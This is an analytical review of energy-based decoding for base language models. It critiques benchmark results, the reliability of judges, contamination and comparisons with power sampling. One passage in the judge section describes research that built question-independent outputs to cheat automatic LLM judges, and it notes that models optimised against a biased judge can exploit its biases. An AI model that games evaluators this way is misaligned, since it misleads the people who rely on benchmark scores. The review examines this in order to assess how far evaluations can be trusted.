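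Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B still do badly with EBD. Their MT-Bench scores of 3.7 and 4.2 are below the 4.5 that Zheng and colleagues reported for Alpaca-7B in 2023, though a different judge could explain some of the gap. The evidence for Llama-3-8B's gain on AlpacaEval is weak. A second table in the EBD paper, on the effect of fine-tuning, repeats the direct score of 1.5 but gives an average EBD score of 1.6. Wang and colleagues do not explain what that average covers or why it is lower than the earlier figure of 3.9.

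Gains in percentage points exaggerate some of the differences between models, because even a clear improvement adds few points when the win rate is near zero. The odds of winning give a fairer comparison. EBD multiplied those odds by about 2.6 for Llama-3-8B, 3.5 for Mistral-7B, 2.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.3 for Olmo-3-7B, so these four models gained similar amounts from very different starting points. Qwen3-8B-Base remains an exception, with its odds multiplied by about 8.

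The base model largely determines how high a score EBD can reach, and something about Qwen3-8B-Base also made its gain much larger. The three models that score highest under EBD are the ones whose developers included instruction data before post-training, but five models are too few to separate the effect of that data from general ability.

The models rank differently on WritingBench, where Olmo-3-7B gained the most (1.3 points) and Qwen3-8B-Base gained only 0.7, the second-smallest improvement. WritingBench scores also varied with no clear pattern when Wang and colleagues tried reward models of four sizes with a larger base model, Qwen2.5-14B. From the smallest reward model to the largest, the scores were 3.7, 4.2, 3.7 and 4.2. These 0.5-point swings are almost as large as the gains for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base. The EBD paper reports no error bars or repeated runs for any of these scores,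 so the smaller improvements are less certain than they appear in the table.

### Why the gains can be large

Wang and colleagues argue that continuing the prompt does the most damage on open-ended tasks. The benchmarks' scoring methods support this. A program that marks mathematics extracts the final answer and ignores the text around it, so a rambling output can still get full marks. A judge scores the whole reply, so a base model that gives decent advice and then invents another user's question may lose the comparison because of the extra text. A reply that never addresses the request will almost always lose to GPT-4 Turbo.

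Zheng and colleagues asked LLaMA-13B, an early base model from Meta, a multiple-choice question about the Federal Reserve buying bonds, then asked for three examples of how this would affect the user's daily life. The model listed "Increasing the money supply" and then repeated it twice with small additions. Yet on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it did nearly as well as Vicuna-13B, a version of the same model fine-tuned on conversations (47.0 against 52.1). On MT-Bench, LLaMA-13B scored 2.6 and Vicuna-13B 6.4.

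A model's judged scores can also rise a lot without the model gaining much knowledge. In the same work, fine-tuning the smaller LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.7 to 6.0, while its knowledge score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a small dataset can quickly teach a style that GPT-4 prefers. Reward-guided decoding could produce a similar shift by selecting answers in that style.

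Turning non-answers into answers probably explains only a small part of Qwen3-8B-Base's AlpacaEval gain. The model already scored 6.1 on MT-Bench with direct decoding. As a rough approximation, if the judge gave every non-answer 1 and every real answer 8, an average of 6.1 would mean that the model answered about 73% of the time. If it answered the same share of AlpacaEval prompts, turning every non-answer into an ordinary answer would multiply the win rate by about 1.4, from 8.8% to roughly 12%. The remaining rise to 44.5% would have to come from existing answers becoming better or closer to what the judge prefers.

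The sampling settings may also have lowered the baseline's scores. Wang and colleagues report a temperature of 1 for all sampling-based methods, whereas Wu and colleagues used 0.7 for WritingBench and allowed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. At temperature 1, one unlikely token can spoil the rest of a long answer. EBD discards many such answers, but a user could avoid some of them with less compute by changing the settings. Power sampling raised Qwen3-8B-Base's AlpacaEval score to 29.2, a gain more than half as large as EBD's, although it lowered 13 of the 15 scores in the comparison.

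Ordinary selection also contributes to EBD's advantage, but the paper doesn't compare EBD with best-of-N using the same reward model. On the 2024 AlpacaEval leaderboard, best-of-16 selection alone raised the win rate of Samba-CoE-v0.2 from 21.8% to 27.0%. Most of the improvement remained after adjusting for length, with the win rate rising from 27.6% to 31.5%. Selection might help a base model more, because its drafts vary more in quality, or less, if few of them are usable.

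### A misleading average

Wang and colleagues summarise the three benchmarks in a "subjective average", the unweighted mean of their scores. AlpacaEval runs from 0 to 100 and the other two from 1 to 10, so changes in the average mostly reflect AlpacaEval. For Qwen3-8B-Base the average rises from 6.7 to 19.4, and AlpacaEval accounts for 94% of that rise. The same model's MT-Bench score improves by 26% and its WritingBench score by 13%. AlpacaEval's share of the rise is smaller for the other models but never below 66%.

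Stretching the two shorter scales to run from 0 to 100 would make the average gain about 5 points for Llama-3-8B, 10 for Mistral-7B, 13 for Olmo-3-7B, 14 for Qwen2.5-7B and 20 for Qwen3-8B-Base. The largest gain would be about four times the smallest, compared with eleven times in the published average. This average would still treat a percentage of wins and a grade as if they measured the same thing, so the separate scores are more informative than any average.

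### How far automated judges can be trusted

There is good evidence that automated judges agree with people about ordinary model outputs. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human vote 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality. Telling a reply that fulfils a request from one that ignores it should be among the easiest distinctions for a judge to make.

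With the length adjustment, AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous models. The five models that Dubois and colleagues compared stayed in the same order when Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. On WritingBench, the dedicated judge agreed with human annotators 83% of the time.

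These checks did not separately examine answers selected by a scoring model at decoding time, if they included any. A judge can rank ordinary models correctly and still overrate outputs that a decoder has chosen for features that raise the judge's scores. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns of the same problem in training, where models optimised against a biased judge may learn to exploit its biases instead of improving. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built fixed outputs that did not depend on the question and still reached a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a score of 9.55 on MT-Bench. They designed those outputs to deceive the judge, which EBD does not do, but the result shows that a high score does not prove an answer is good.

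### Tastes that the reward model and the judge may share

If the reward model and the judge share a bias unrelated to quality, such as scoring long answers higher, EBD can raise its grade without improving its answers.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the reward model's score is quality plus a × style, and the judge's grade is quality plus b × style, where quality and style vary independently and by the same amount. If a decoder selects for a higher reward score, the share of the resulting rise in the judge's grade that comes from style is

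a × b / (1 + a × b)

If the reward model and the judge both weight style half as much as quality, style accounts for 20% of the gain in the judge's score. This share rises to 50% if both weight style and quality equally, and falls to zero if either ignores style. A reward model biased towards style therefore makes selection less effective at improving quality, but it inflates the benchmark result only when the judge has the same bias.

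In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models and general models acting as judges favour length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. They rewrote GPT-4o answers to increase one of these features at a time. Four reward models and three judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) then chose between the two versions. For each feature, three people also judged each of 100 pairs. On average, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The presence of these features had a correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with the human ones.

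The judges and reward models shared only some of these biases. Both favoured vague answers more than people did. The judges also preferred answers that flattered the user about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, while the reward models were close to the human rate. The reward models disagreed with people about list formatting in only about 15% of cases, so a shared preference for lists may reflect what readers want. Some stylistic gains are real improvements, since formatting is part of what makes an answer useful.

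Length is the best-documented shared preference. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that reward models favour longer responses, as judges do. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) lists length, answer order and model family among the known influences on judges, and shows that a statistical correction after grading can reduce the errors they cause while making the judge more accurate. The EBD paper reports no such correction. It also doesn't give the lengths of its open-ended answers, so readers can't estimate the effect of length directly.

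The 2024 experiments with AlpacaEval give a rough idea of how much answer length can affect the win rate. Across six models, asking for detail instead of brevity multiplied the unadjusted win rate by 1.4 to 2.8. EBD multiplied the win rate by 1.9 for Olmo-3-7B and 2.4 for Qwen2.5-7B, both within that range. If the published EBD scores are not adjusted for length, longer answers could explain a large part of those two gains. The fivefold increase for Qwen3-8B-Base is harder to explain by length alone.

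The EBD paper's appendix also gives some evidence against a general push towards longer text. Of its 30 examples, 29 give token counts for both methods, and EBD's answer is shorter in 20 of those. However, the examples all come from mathematics and science, where a reward model may favour a quick route to the final answer, and none come from the open-ended benchmarks.

A judge may also favour text shaped by a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two base models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama-3.3-70B, and used the same three models as judges. They measured how far a fine-tuned model's win rate under the related judge exceeded its average under two judges. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the excess was 18% to 20% of that average for comparisons involving Gemini, but only about 1% to 2% for GPT-4o against Llama. The experiment is only an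 analogy for EBD, which would introduce a style through selection rather than training, but it suggests that the effect depends heavily on which models are involved.

Wang and colleagues do not name their reward model either. They tested sizes of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which match the four smallest Qwen3 models, so it may well come from that family. If they used the standard WritingBench judge, which is based on Qwen2.5, then related models both guided and graded the answers. But Qwen3-8B-Base gained far more on AlpacaEval, whose standard judge is from OpenAI, than on WritingBench. A bias towards Qwen-like text is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the AlpacaEval gain, the most striking result. A general bias towards polished, detailed answers, common to many reward models and judges, may still have contributed, and human ratings of the same outputs would help to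 measure it.

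## Results on mathematics, science and code

Wang and colleagues also tested EBD on Math500, GPQA and HumanEval, whose answers can be checked. EBD beat direct decoding on all three benchmarks for all five base models, though some of the gains come from clearer formatting or from guessing.

### How the benchmarks are scored

The Math500 problems come from mathematics competitions and cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus. The marking program usually looks for a boxed final answer and compares it with a reference, but it can fail to recognise different ways of writing the same answer. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, found that one common marking program rejected a correct ¼ because the model had used a different typesetting command for the fraction. Both programs they tried rejected "C" when the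 reference was "(C)". Wang and colleagues do not describe their marking program.

On GPQA, guessing scores 0.25 on average. Nearly all the GPQA scores in the EBD experiments are consistent with a set of 198 questions, the size of the widely used GPQA Diamond subset. With so few questions, guessing would usually score between 0.19 and 0.31.

HumanEval has 164 Python tasks. Each prompt gives the start of a function and a description of what it should do. The model has to continue the text, which base models already do, and a program runs the completed function against a set of tests.

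### EBD's scores

In each cell, the first number is the share correct with direct decoding and the second is the share with EBD.

| Base model | Math500 | GPQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.016 → 0.042 | 0.152 → 0.237 | 0.299 → 0.506 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.010 → 0.032 | 0.167 → 0.241 | 0.147 → 0.232 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.558 → 0.720 | 0.222 → 0.328 | 0.415 → 0.622 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.690 → 0.792 | 0.343 → 0.414 | 0.598 → 0.689 |
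| Olmo-3-7B | 0.366 → 0.704 | 0.303 → 0.343 | 0.317 → 0.567 |

The largest gain is on Math500, where Olmo-3-7B solved 169 more problems with EBD. Qwen2.5-7B solved 81 more, which brought it close to its post-trained version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 72.8% with greedy decoding in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from a slightly later release than Llama-3-8B, scored 43.6% in the same paper, so EBD closed very little of the gap for Llama-3-8B.

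The HumanEval gains range from 8.5 to 25 points. Little of this improvement can come from getting the base model to answer the prompt instead of continuing it, because on HumanEval the continuation is the answer. EBD more likely helps by choosing among several attempts and discarding programs that one unlikely token has spoiled.

The HumanEval gains also depend on which reward model guides the search. The main results match those obtained with the smallest of the four reward models. With the three larger ones, Qwen3-8B-Base scored between 0.597 and 0.610, close to its direct score of 0.598.

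### Guessing on GPQA

On GPQA, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B score well below chance with direct decoding and just under it with EBD. A model that picked a random letter on 61% of questions and gave no usable answer to the rest would score about 0.152, which is Llama-3-8B's score with direct decoding. If it picked a random letter on 95% of questions, it would score about 0.237, which is Llama-3-8B's score with EBD. The whole gain could therefore come from the model choosing an option more often, even if every choice were random.

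The printed examples fit this explanation. The appendix has six GPQA examples for Llama-3-8B, and in three of them EBD's entire output is a boxed letter. Wang and colleagues write that in one of these EBD "solves the problem with striking efficiency". But EBD is marked correct in all 30 of their examples, so they include none of its wrong guesses. Even a correct letter may be due more to the reward model than to the base model, because if the base model proposes several letters, a reward model that scores the right one highest can select it.

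Qwen2.5-7B rose from about chance to 0.328, a score guessing would rarely produce, but with two of the larger reward models it scored only 0.277 and 0.273, both within the range of guessing. Qwen3-8B-Base and Olmo-3-7B scored above 0.25 even without EBD, so their results are better evidence of scientific ability. EBD added 14 correct answers for Qwen3-8B-Base and only 8 for Olmo-3-7B, a difference small enough to be luck.

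### Boxed answers and correct answers

Wang and colleagues also report a valid response rate, the share of Math500 outputs that contain a boxed answer. The table shows this rate and the accuracy for direct decoding and EBD. The last column gives the accuracy among outputs with a boxed answer, calculated as accuracy divided by the valid response rate. This assumes that only boxed answers count as correct. Dolly and Hybrid are two sets of fine-tuning data.

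| Model | Boxed | Correct | Correct among boxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.2% → 28.5% | 1.6% → 4.2% | 50% → 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.5% → 31.0% | 1.7% → 2.4% | 49% → 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B + Dolly | 51.0% → 73.0% | 4.8% → 13.6% | 9% → 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B + Hybrid | 54.0% → 72.0% | 4.6% → 15.0% | 9% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.2% → 80.9% | 62.8% → 64.8% | 84% → 80% |

For Llama-3-8B, EBD raised the share of responses with a boxed answer by 25.3 points but accuracy by only 2.6, so about one in ten of the additional boxes held a correct answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, about one in forty did. Accuracy would have risen much more if these models had already been solving the problems and only omitting the box.

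Other experiments show that a model's ability to follow an answer format can differ from its ability to solve the problem. In *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026), the base model Qwen3.5-4B scored 0 out of 200 because it did not reliably end with the required answer line, although spot checks found correct reasoning. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a base model with about a billion parameters put 62.6% of its GSM8K outputs in the required tags but got only 0.08% of the questions right. Some of the tagged outputs repeated the question or contained fragments of web code.

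Worked examples can also improve accuracy without making a base model reliably follow the required format. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three examples in the prompt raised the accuracy of the base model Gemma-2-9B by 20 to 54 points, but at most 22% of its outputs used the required numbered steps.

*Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* used a language model to find the final answer in a base model's output. Applying this more lenient extraction method to direct decoding and EBD would show how many correct answers the scoring missed because they were not boxed.

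### EBD after light fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separately on two datasets, Dolly and Hybrid. Dolly contains general instructions with human-written responses. Hybrid contains 10,000 examples drawn from Dolly, GSM8K, short Python problems and school science questions.

After either kind of fine-tuning, the model boxed about half of its direct answers to Math500, but fewer than 5% of all answers were correct. EBD then raised accuracy by 8.8 points for the Dolly model and 10.4 for the Hybrid model, compared with a gain of 0.7 points before fine-tuning. If EBD had only made the models box more answers, and the same share of boxed answers had been correct, accuracy would have risen by about two points in each case. Most of the improvement therefore came from better answers. This makes sense because EBD selects among a model's own drafts, and fine-tuning gave it more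 good drafts to choose from.

A separate table gives EBD's scores at each stage on four benchmarks.

| Fine-tuning | Math500 | GPQA | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.030 | 0.173 | 0.476 | 1.6 |
| Dolly | 0.134 | 0.272 | 0.459 | 2.0 |
| Hybrid | 0.143 | 0.316 | 0.455 | 3.3 |

Fine-tuning raises scores on everything except code. Wang and colleagues explain that fine-tuning teaches a model to follow instructions by suppressing some of the ways it would otherwise continue a text. They argue that this helps with mathematics, science and open-ended requests but hurts code completion, which the base model already does well. They say EBD avoids the problem because it favours better outputs without suppressing any of the model's existing behaviour.

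The evidence for this explanation is weak. The drop from 0.476 to 0.455 is about three problems out of 164. The paper gives no direct-decoding scores for the fine-tuned models on HumanEval, so we can't tell from the table whether fine-tuning made the model worse at code or made EBD less effective. EBD also suppresses outputs in a sense, by making low-scoring ones much rarer without changing the model's weights.

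The comparison between stages may also mix two base models. The fine-tuned models started from Llama-3.1-8B, but the row for direct decoding without fine-tuning matches Llama-3-8B's main results on all four benchmarks to three decimal places. The EBD row without fine-tuning matches neither model's EBD results elsewhere in the paper, so its base model is unclear.

### Inconsistent figures and doubtful examples

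In the main table, EBD raises Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on Math500 from 55.8% to 72.0%, a gain of 16.2 points. In the table on boxed answers, accuracy rises from 62.8% to 64.8%, a gain of 2.0 points. The difference between the tables is too large to attribute confidently to ordinary sampling variation, and Wang and colleagues do not explain it. Llama-3-8B's figures are the same in both tables.

They may also have tuned the method on the test questions. They do not say which questions they used to search over β and the number of rounds, but the best accuracy in that search, 0.792, is exactly Qwen3-8B-Base's Math500 score in the main results. The match could be a coincidence, and any resulting inflation is probably small, since they report that accuracy changed little for β between 3.0 and 4.5.

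Some of the printed examples do not support the marks they received:

- **Case 2** asks for the product of a reaction between a sulphur-containing ring and an oxygen-containing one. The correct option is C. The molecule named in EBD's answer is option B, which has the sulphur and oxygen in each other's places. The paper counts it as correct and says that the marking matched the chemical structure.
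- **Case 4** asks for the number of stereoisomers of a compound. EBD gives the correct total of 16, but explains it by four stereocentres. The molecule has two stereocentres and two double bonds that can each take two forms. The paper calls this "a clean, correct enumeration".
- **Case 30** asks for a molecular formula from spectral data. The direct output printed beside it discusses the concentration of calcium ions, which belongs to a different question, yet the paper marks it correct.

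Three examples are too few to show how often the marking went wrong. But EBD's GPQA gains amount to only 8 to 21 questions per model, so a few errors could matter. The mistakes do not all help EBD, since the third example favours direct decoding.

### Scores that depend on the prompt

Changing the prompt can move a base model's score by more than EBD does. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on Math500 with greedy decoding. It scored 67.6% when given only the question and 40.0% when the question was in Qwen's official chat format. The post-trained version's score barely changed, from 72.8% with only the question to 72.2% in the chat format.

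The 67.6% also suggests that greedy decoding, which produces a single answer and needs much less compute, could achieve most of EBD's gain for this model. Greedy decoding scores 11.8 points above the direct result in the main EBD table, while EBD scores 16.2 points above it. This comparison is approximate because the two experiments used different length limits and may have marked answers differently. Greedy decoding does not account for EBD's gain on Qwen3-8B-Base, where it scored 70.8% in the tests by Wu and colleagues, close to the direct result of 69.0% and well below EBD's 79.2%.

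The best prompt depends on the model. The bare question worked best for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in Liu and colleagues' tests, but the Llama and DeepSeek base models answered questions more often with a suitable format. Even for Qwen, the bare question isn't always best. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) reports that a Qwen instruction format gave the best overall accuracy on a multilingual version of Math500. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) also reports large differences between prompt formats for the bigger Qwen2.5-32B base model.

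*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a recent base model, found that worked examples with longer solutions generally raised Math500 scores. For harder problems, the model's developers left out worked examples because the examples could limit how long the model reasoned.

Wang and colleagues do not test how their results change with the prompt. A direct score measures the model with one prompt, and EBD's gain over that score could shrink or grow with a different prompt.

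### Test questions in the training data

A base model may also have seen the test problems during training. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each Math500 problem and checked whether they reproduced the rest word for word. Qwen2.5-7B did so for 21.2% of the problems, Qwen3-8B-Base for 32.0% and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen2.5 models, none of the three reproduced the rest of any problem.

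The Qwen models could often answer the unfinished problems as well. Given the first 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-7B produced the correct answer 30.8% of the time, Qwen3-8B-Base 42.6% and Llama-3.1-8B 2.4%. Llama's low score suggests that few of the problems are easy to complete or guess. Wu and colleagues conclude that Math500 problems, probably with solutions, were in the Qwen training data.

Contamination affects both direct decoding and EBD, but it could still enlarge EBD's gain over direct decoding. If a model has memorised a solution but only sometimes reproduces it, drawing more answers and selecting the best will recover it more often. Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect in reinforcement learning. Training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's Math500 score, but on newly generated arithmetic problems only correct rewards brought steady improvement.

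EBD could be tested on the same kind of fresh problems, which Wu and colleagues generate automatically by combining numbers and operations into expressions of up to 20 steps. The exact questions are therefore very unlikely to be in any training set, so a gain on them would be better evidence that EBD improves mathematical reasoning in Qwen models. Wu and colleagues did not test Olmo-3-7B, which gained the most on Math500, so it is unclear whether memorisation contributed to that result.

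### Base and post-trained models with twenty attempts

Munjal and colleagues compared eight base models, each with its post-trained version, at sizes from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. They measured pass@20, the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in 20 attempts.

On GSM8K with no worked examples in the prompt, most of the base models scored far higher than their post-trained versions. The base version of Llama-3-70B scored 90.8% and the post-trained version 58.2%. For Kimi-K2, the largest model, the scores were 98.9% and 67.6%. With eight worked examples, the gaps nearly disappeared. On Math500, post-training helped the small Llama and SmolLM models a lot but made little consistent difference to the largest models. The Math500 results also depended on the marking program. The base version of Qwen3-14B led the post-trained version by 10.8 points under one program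 and by only 0.8 points under another.

The comparison favours the base models, partly because their sampling method starts each attempt with a different first token, which makes the attempts varied. The post-trained models sampled at a temperature of 0.05, so their 20 attempts would have been nearly identical. If a model gets a question right 10% of the time, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of including a correct answer, while 20 copies of one attempt still have a 10% chance. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they sampled the two kinds of model differently.

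The answer format differed too. A small language model extracted answers from the base models' free text, while the post-trained models had to put theirs in a structured data format. This may explain why, on GSM8K without examples in the prompt, the post-trained Qwen3-0.6B scored 84.8% while the post-trained Kimi-K2, with over a thousand times as many parameters, scored 67.6%.

Base models also beat six of the eight post-trained models on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations. But the base version of Qwen3-0.6B scored 93.3% on the diagnosis questions and 5.0% on questions about dates. The diagnosis questions typically ask for a small whole number, which is easy to guess correctly in 20 varied attempts. The tables may also contain copying errors. The base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama-3B have identical scores in six of seven MedCalc categories, and Qwen3-8B without examples has the same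 scores in every category as Qwen3-0.6B with one example.

These results are therefore weak evidence that base models reason better than post-trained ones. They are more useful as a rough upper limit for selection, because pass@20 is the score a decoder would get if it always picked a correct answer when any of the 20 samples contained one. For Qwen3-8B-Base on Math500, that limit is 83.0% or 85.8%, depending on the marking program. Direct decoding scores 69.0% and EBD scores 79.2%, so EBD closes more than half the gap between direct decoding and either limit.

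EBD has more room for improvement with Llama models. The 3-billion-parameter Llama base model solved at least 29.0% of Math500 problems with 20 attempts at each, while EBD reached 4.2% with the larger Llama-3-8B. Some of the gap arises because the 3-billion-parameter result used more lenient answer extraction and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The remaining gap still suggests that Llama base models can solve many more of these problems than their EBD scores imply, and that EBD either fails to sample correct solutions or fails to keep them.

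## Sampling by the base model's own likelihood, without a reward

A decoder can also select answers without a reward model, by favouring text that is highly probable under the base model. Power sampling is the main method of this kind. On checkable tasks it achieves between a quarter and nine tenths of EBD's average gain, depending on the model, but it lowers most scores on open-ended tasks.

### The power distribution

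Aayush Karan and Yilun Du introduced power sampling in October 2025, in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Its target, the power distribution, raises the base model's probability for each complete answer to a power α greater than 1:

π(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Z

Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. If the base model makes one answer twice as likely as another, the power distribution at α = 4 makes it 16 times as likely.

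*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) shows that the power distribution p^α is a reward-tilted distribution whose score is the base model's own log-probability. Setting S(y) = log p(y | x) turns p × exp(β × S) into p^(1 + β), so α = 4 corresponds to β = 3. Power sampling and EBD therefore have targets of the same form, but their scores come from different sources.

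Lowering the temperature to 1/α also raises probabilities to the power α, but one token at a time, which gives a different result. Karan and Du illustrate this with two-token texts in which each token is either a or b. The text "aa" never occurs, and the other three have weights of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.25. The table shows these weights rescaled to percentages.

| Text | Weight | Direct decoding | Temperature 0.5 | Power distribution, α = 2 |
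|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.40 | 44% | 39% | 56% |
| ba | 0.25 | 28% | 30% | 22% |
| bb | 0.25 | 28% | 30% | 22% |

At temperature 0.5, the decoder adds the weights of all texts that start with a given token and then squares the total, which gives 0.40² = 0.16 for a and 0.50² = 0.25 for b. The power distribution squares the weight of each complete text before adding, which gives 0.16 for a, which starts one text, and 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 for b, which starts two. So the lower temperature makes the most likely text rarer, while the power distribution makes it more common.

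According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), the power distribution gives more weight to tokens with a few high-likelihood completions. By a formula in *Reasoning with Sampling*, at α = 4 a token with one possible completion gets more weight than a token that is 30 times more likely but has 100 equally likely completions. Karan and Du argue that this helps with reasoning, where one wrong token can lead to many poor continuations. It could hurt open-ended answers, because good advice can take many forms, each unlikely on its own.

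### The original sampler and its results

Karan and Du approximate the target with Metropolis–Hastings at α = 4. Their decoder generates text in blocks of 192 tokens, up to a limit of 3,072. After adding each block, it takes 10 steps. In each step, it picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything from there to the end of the current block, and accepts or rejects the new version.

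The base model does the rewriting at temperature 0.25, so its probabilities don't cancel as they do in EBD. For each position, let c be the sum of p(token)⁴ over the whole vocabulary. This is close to 1 when one token is almost certain and close to 0 when many are plausible. A token drawn at temperature 0.25 has probability p(token)⁴ / c, so the fourth powers drop out of the acceptance rule, leaving

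min(1, product of c over the new ending / product of c over the old ending)

The decoder therefore tends to keep endings in which each next token was easy to predict.

Generating an average Math500 answer of 679 tokens takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as direct decoding. This factor grows in proportion to the answer's length, so it would reach 40 for an answer at the length limit.

The table gives scores in percent. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method, which Karan and Du applied to each model using competition mathematics problems.

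| Model | Method | Math500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Direct | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.05 |
| | Temperature 0.25 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.29 |
| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.59 |
| | After GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Direct | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.61 |
| | Temperature 0.25 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.09 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.88 |
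| | After GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.38 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Direct | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.82 |
| | Temperature 0.25 | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.15 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.65 |
| | After GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.74 |

On Math500, power sampling came within four points of GRPO for both Qwen models without changing any weights. But lowering the temperature alone accounted for 13.0 of the 20.8 points that Qwen2.5-7B gained over direct decoding at temperature 1, and 19.4 of the 25.2 that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained.

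Power sampling beat GRPO on HumanEval for all three models, but this is a weak test because the GRPO training covered only mathematics and made Phi-3.5-mini-instruct worse at code. Karan and Du list Phi-3.5-mini-instruct as a base model, but its developers had already tuned it to follow instructions, so only the results for the two Qwen models are evidence about base models. Those two models gained less than two points on AlpacaEval.

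### The same method on five base models

Wang and colleagues reran power sampling as their main comparison for EBD. Each cell lists the direct decoding score first, then the power sampling score.

| Base model | Math500 (%) | GPQA (%) | HumanEval (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.6 → 0.8 | 15.2 → 15.7 | 29.9 → 42.1 | 1.5 → 2.3 | 3.0 → 1.9 | 1.7 → 1.2 |
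| Mistral-7B | 1.0 → 0.6 | 16.7 → 18.2 | 14.7 → 18.9 | 2.2 → 1.6 | 2.9 → 2.3 | 1.9 → 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.8 → 66.4 | 22.2 → 30.3 | 41.5 → 57.3 | 8.6 → 7.5 | 5.4 → 4.6 | 3.2 → 1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 69.0 → 79.2 | 34.3 → 40.9 | 59.8 → 66.5 | 8.8 → 29.2 | 6.1 → 6.0 | 5.2 → 3.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 36.6 → 46.4 | 30.3 → 26.8 | 31.7 → 41.5 | 14.6 → 12.7 | 6.3 → 4.8 | 3.3 → 1.7 |

Power sampling raised 12 of the 15 scores on checkable tasks. For Qwen3-8B-Base, adding the reward model barely improved results on these tasks. EBD tied with power sampling on Math500, answered one more GPQA question correctly and solved four more HumanEval problems. The reward model helped Olmo-3-7B much more, with EBD scoring 70.4% on Math500 compared with 46.4% for power sampling.

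On open-ended tasks, MT-Bench and WritingBench scores fell for all five models, and AlpacaEval scores fell for three. The WritingBench losses were the most consistent, at 0.5 to 1.6 points on a ten-point scale. These losses fit Wang and colleagues' objection that likelihood alone can favour continuing the prompt, but their printed examples compare EBD only with direct decoding, so readers can't check power sampling's outputs. The results for Qwen3-8B-Base are hard to explain simply, because its AlpacaEval score more than tripled while its WritingBench score dropped by 1.5 points.

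The two papers' results for Qwen2.5-7B differ. On Math500, power sampling raised the score by 20.8 points in the original experiments and by 10.6 in the rerun. On AlpacaEval, the score rose from 7.05 to 8.59 in the original but fell from 8.63 to 7.51 in the rerun. The AlpacaEval difference may be mostly noise, since chance can easily move a score by a point with 805 prompts and a win rate near 8%. The judges or prompts may also have differed.

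The sampling temperature could matter more. Karan and Du sampled their proposals at temperature 0.25, or 0.5 for AlpacaEval, because these values worked best. If the rerun used a temperature of 1 for these proposals too, the decoder started from much noisier drafts with a similarly limited search, and the rerun understates what the method can do. The open-ended losses therefore need to be checked in a second rerun with the original settings.

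### When likelier answers are better answers

Tomihari and Sato derive a condition for power sampling to help. Let r(y) be the true quality of an answer. As α increases, the average quality under the power distribution changes at the rate

d/dα E[r(y)] = Cov(r(y), log p(y | x))

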